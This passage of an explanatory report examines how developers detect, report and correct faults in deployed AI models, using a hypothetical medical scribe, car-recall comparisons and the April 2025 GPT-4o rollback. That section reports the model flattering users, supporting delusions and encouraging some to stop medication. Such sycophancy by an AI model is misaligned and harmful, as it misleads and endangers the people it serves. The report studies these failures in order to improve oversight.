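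Pooling reports can also hide a fault that affects only one vendor. Suppose one vendor receives four reports and the other 19 receive six between them. A total of ten or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so it isn't remarkable. But the chance of a given vendor receiving four or more is only about 0.03%, and the chance of this happening at any of the 20 vendors is about 0.5%. The developer should therefore test both the total and each vendor's count.

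In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose systems that collect individual reports about a particular AI product and act when a pattern appears. They base the idea on the American vaccine reporting system, in which officials look for side effects that occur more often than expected. In one hypothetical example, a hospital collects reports about an AI scribe and finds that it keeps making errors in visits about pregnancy complications. The hospital tells the vendor and gives its maternity staff temporary instructions. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

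The hospital in their example would find only patterns in its own reports. To find a pattern across hospitals, somebody needs reports from all of them and the total number of consultations those reports were drawn from. A host can count sessions, but usually only the vendors know how many were medical consultations. If the developer can't get that number, it can at least compare the old and new versions at vendors that run both.

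### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented correction of a widely used model is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that the updated model praised almost any idea they shared. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans, and Dai and colleagues mention that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

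OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to approve the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the test and trial results were positive and the testers' doubts were subjective.

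| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was behaving badly, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Had finished for free users; paying users were still waiting |

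The last row comes from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduced. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI first made a quick, partial repair, then used the extra day to return to the old version without causing new faults. It had advantages that the scribe's developer would lack. It ran both the model and the product, it still had the previous version, and millions of people could see the problem for themselves. Complaints on social media reveal only the kind of failure that people want to share, as Dai and colleagues point out, so they are unlikely to reveal a blank allergy line.

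Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It admitted that it hadn't announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle, and said it would announce subtle changes in future and explain their known limitations. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. That fits the promise to block launches, though one withheld model is little evidence of how carefully OpenAI checks its routine updates.

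### A customer's evidence in 2026

No public account from 2026 seems to describe a deployer's report that led a developer to retrain or replace a model. In the nearest case, customers' complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, led the company to change the product around the model.

One of those customers was Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ (2026), she published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to research the problem first. Anthropic's later explanation fits the symptoms she described but doesn't confirm all her claims. Anthropic thanked its users without naming anyone, so it isn't clear how much her analysis contributed.

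| Anthropic's change | Purpose | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Stop long waits that made the tool appear frozen | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | Make it faster to resume a session | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | Make a wordy new model more concise | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug in the second change took more than a week to find. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause.

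Customers resented how long Anthropic took to give them an answer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denied being less than open. A software executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that the full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic could have said early on, with little harm to itself, that it was investigating and hadn't ruled out a fault.

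### Choosing a remedy

The developer or its partners can respond to the missing allergies in five ways.

| Remedy | For the missing allergies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The host returns vendors to the May version of the model | Vendors lose the new version's improvements, and the old version must still be available |
| Filter | Software compares each transcript with the note and stops any note that omits an allergy | It does nothing for the insurer or the law firm |
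| Retraining | The developer trains the model on conversations in which people mention facts in passing | It is slow and may change other behaviour |
| Restricted use | The developer tells vendors not to use the new version for medical notes | Some vendors may ignore the instruction |
| Withdrawal | The developer or host switches the new version off | Products that worked well stop working too |

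Rollback is the obvious first choice here. At the rates the vendor found, it would cut blank allergy lines at a large hospital group from about five a day to one every two days. The choice would be harder if the old version had a worse fault, such as inventing doses.

The vendor can add a filter at the same time, because even the old version misses some allergies. The developer then has more time to retrain the model. Withdrawing a model without replacing it makes sense only when continued use is more dangerous than having no tool. Doctors can type their own notes for a week, but an emergency call centre that relies on a model to translate calls may not have enough interpreters to do without it.

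### Copies that the developer can't replace

A rollback by the host reaches only the vendors that accept automatic updates. Others use a *pinned* version, which stays the same until they switch versions or the host retires it. Pinning would have protected the hospital from the unannounced change that caused its problem. But a vendor that pinned the faulty version will keep using it after the developer releases a better one.

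| How the vendor uses the model | Who has to act | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with automatic updates | The host | Replace it for everyone |
| Hosted and pinned | The vendor | Warn the vendor and agree a retirement date with the host |
| Fine-tuned copy | The vendor, which has to repeat its training on the corrected model | Provide the corrected model and a test for the fault |
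| Downloaded open weights | Whoever downloaded them | Publish a warning and a corrected version |

A fine-tuned copy may have inherited the fault, and the vendor can find out only by testing it. Getting a fix to every copy of an open-weight model is even harder, because people can modify a downloaded model and publish the result under another name. The developer can't recall those copies, so before release it should set up a public page for safety notices and tell users to subscribe.

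### What car recalls suggest

A carmaker that announces a recall also depends on other people to act. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), about 61% of vehicles had been repaired by the fifth quarter of recalls that major manufacturers announced between 2010 and 2022. The rate was roughly 80% when the repair was available within 60 days, but about 50% when owners had to wait a year. It was also higher for newer cars, whose owners still visit dealers regularly. These are associations, and NHTSA warns that it has no data on factors such as owners' incomes or how serious they thought the danger was.

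The recalls of Takata's airbags had low completion rates at first. Many of the cars were old, and replacement parts were scarce. By the fifth quarter, Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12% of the vehicles in its Takata recalls, compared with 70% in its other recalls. In January 2020, four years after the government's mass recall, about 28% of the vehicles still needed repairs, Axios (2020) reported. By 2026, more than 4.8 million vehicles still needed repairs, Dealership Guy reported, citing the vehicle-history company CARFAX.

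Still, the effort to repair them did better than most recalls of old cars, according to the independent monitor of the Takata recalls, whose findings NHTSA published. NHTSA made carmakers send scarce parts to the most dangerous cars first. Some manufacturers also told owners to stop driving their cars. For 2006 Ford Rangers under such a warning, the repair rate rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018, NHTSA reported. The warning probably helped, though other things changed too. In February 2026 Chrysler's parent company, FCA, gave the same warning for the roughly 225,000 vehicles it still had to repair (CollisionWeek, *FCA Issues 'Do Not Drive' Warning for 225,000 Vehicles*, 2026).

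Remote updates can work much faster. In April 2026 Tesla discovered that a new version of its software could leave the reversing camera's screen blank for up to 11 seconds. It stopped releasing that version on 10 April and began sending a corrected one the next day. Hoodline (2026) reported that more than 99.92% of the 218,868 affected cars had installed the correction by the time Tesla filed its recall. NHTSA (2026) dates Tesla's report to 4 May and gives 3 July as the expected date for letters to owners, almost three months after the repair began.

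A hosted model with automatic updates is like the Tesla, while a pinned or downloaded model is more like an old car with a Takata airbag. But a developer that can replace its model overnight may be tempted to test it less. Florian Rohde, who once managed product validation at Tesla, described a similar mindset, in which "you can fix fast so you can take a higher risk", InsideEVs reported.

AI developers could report completion rates for fixes, as carmakers do for recalls. NHTSA divides the number of repaired vehicles by the number recalled, excluding any that have been scrapped, exported or stolen. Suppose 200 vendors use the faulty version: 120 with automatic updates, 50 with pinned versions, 20 with fine-tuned copies and 10 with downloads that the developer knows about. A rollback reaches the 120 with automatic updates, so the completion rate is 60%. If 30 of the vendors with pinned versions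 move within two months, the rate rises to 75%, and the developer needs to call the remaining 50. The rate will be too high if anyone has downloaded the model without telling the developer.

### When a fix breaks another product

Suppose the developer retrains the model to keep facts that people mention in passing. The scribe now records the penicillin allergy. But another vendor had already worked around the fault by adding "List every allergy anyone mentions" to its own prompt. With the corrected model, that vendor's product starts listing a sister's allergy as the patient's, and a doctor chooses a weaker antibiotic. The law firm's summaries may become so long that its software cuts off the end.

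Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code show how easily this happens, since each was meant to solve a problem for some users. Anthropic has since promised to test changes more broadly, release them gradually and allow a waiting period when a change might make the model less capable. Vendors could help by giving the developer a few dozen test cases that their products must pass. These test cases shouldn't include patients' real records.

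Gradual release works only if someone looks at the results. If the developer sends the corrected model to 1% of 100,000 daily sessions, a new fault that affects one session in 200 will appear about five times on the first day, and all five outputs may look normal. Gradual release also leaves everyone else on the faulty version for longer, so for a dangerous fault the host should roll back first, then release the corrected model gradually.

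Vendors that can't switch versions immediately should be able to keep the faulty one for a limited time, provided they know about the danger and have another safeguard. For the scribe, that safeguard could be a doctor checking every allergy line. The developer should set an end date, or some vendors will never switch.

### Who should decide when to warn

The developer usually knows the most about the fault, so it should normally issue the first warning. But it also has the most to lose from a warning and may delay, as GM did with its faulty ignition switch. A developer can guard against this by deciding in advance when it must issue a warning. For example, it could commit to warning every vendor within two working days after its engineers reproduce a failure that could seriously injure someone. A safety officer who doesn't answer to the product team should apply the rule, and a regulator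 should be able to order a warning if that officer refuses.

Developers shouldn't warn deployers about every fault. A vendor that gets 40 notices a month will stop reading them, and a hospital that switches off a useful tool because of a false alarm may put patients at risk in other ways. Minor faults can go in the release notes.

The warning has to go back down the chain that the report came up, from the cloud host to the vendors that rent the model from it, and from them to hospitals. Each contract should set a deadline for forwarding it. The warning should give the affected version and the dates it ran, because correcting the model doesn't correct the notes it has already written. In the example, the hospital needs to search every note since 5 October for missing allergies.

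The public needs to know about a failure if deployers can't reach everyone at risk, or if people can protect themselves. A patient whose allergy is missing from her record can warn her next doctor, but only if the hospital tells her about the omission. Hospitals should contact such patients directly, and the developer should publish a notice if some hospitals may not have received the warning. Coordinated disclosure is better for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

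### Checking that the fix worked

Before closing the case, the developer should tell the vendor and the hospital what it found, which version contains the correction and what it still doesn't know. The vendor can then rerun the original transcript. The faulty version dropped the allergy in 7 of 20 runs. If that rate hadn't changed, the chance of 20 clean runs would be about 1 in 5,500.

That test covers only this patient's conversation, so the vendor should also compare 1,000 new notes with their transcripts. The scribe writes that many in a day at a large hospital group. The faulty model would leave out about five allergies across those notes. It would leave out one or none only about 4% of the time, compared with about 91% for a model as good as the old version. If the vendor finds two or more missing allergies, the hospital should keep checking every allergy line and the developer should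 reopen the case.
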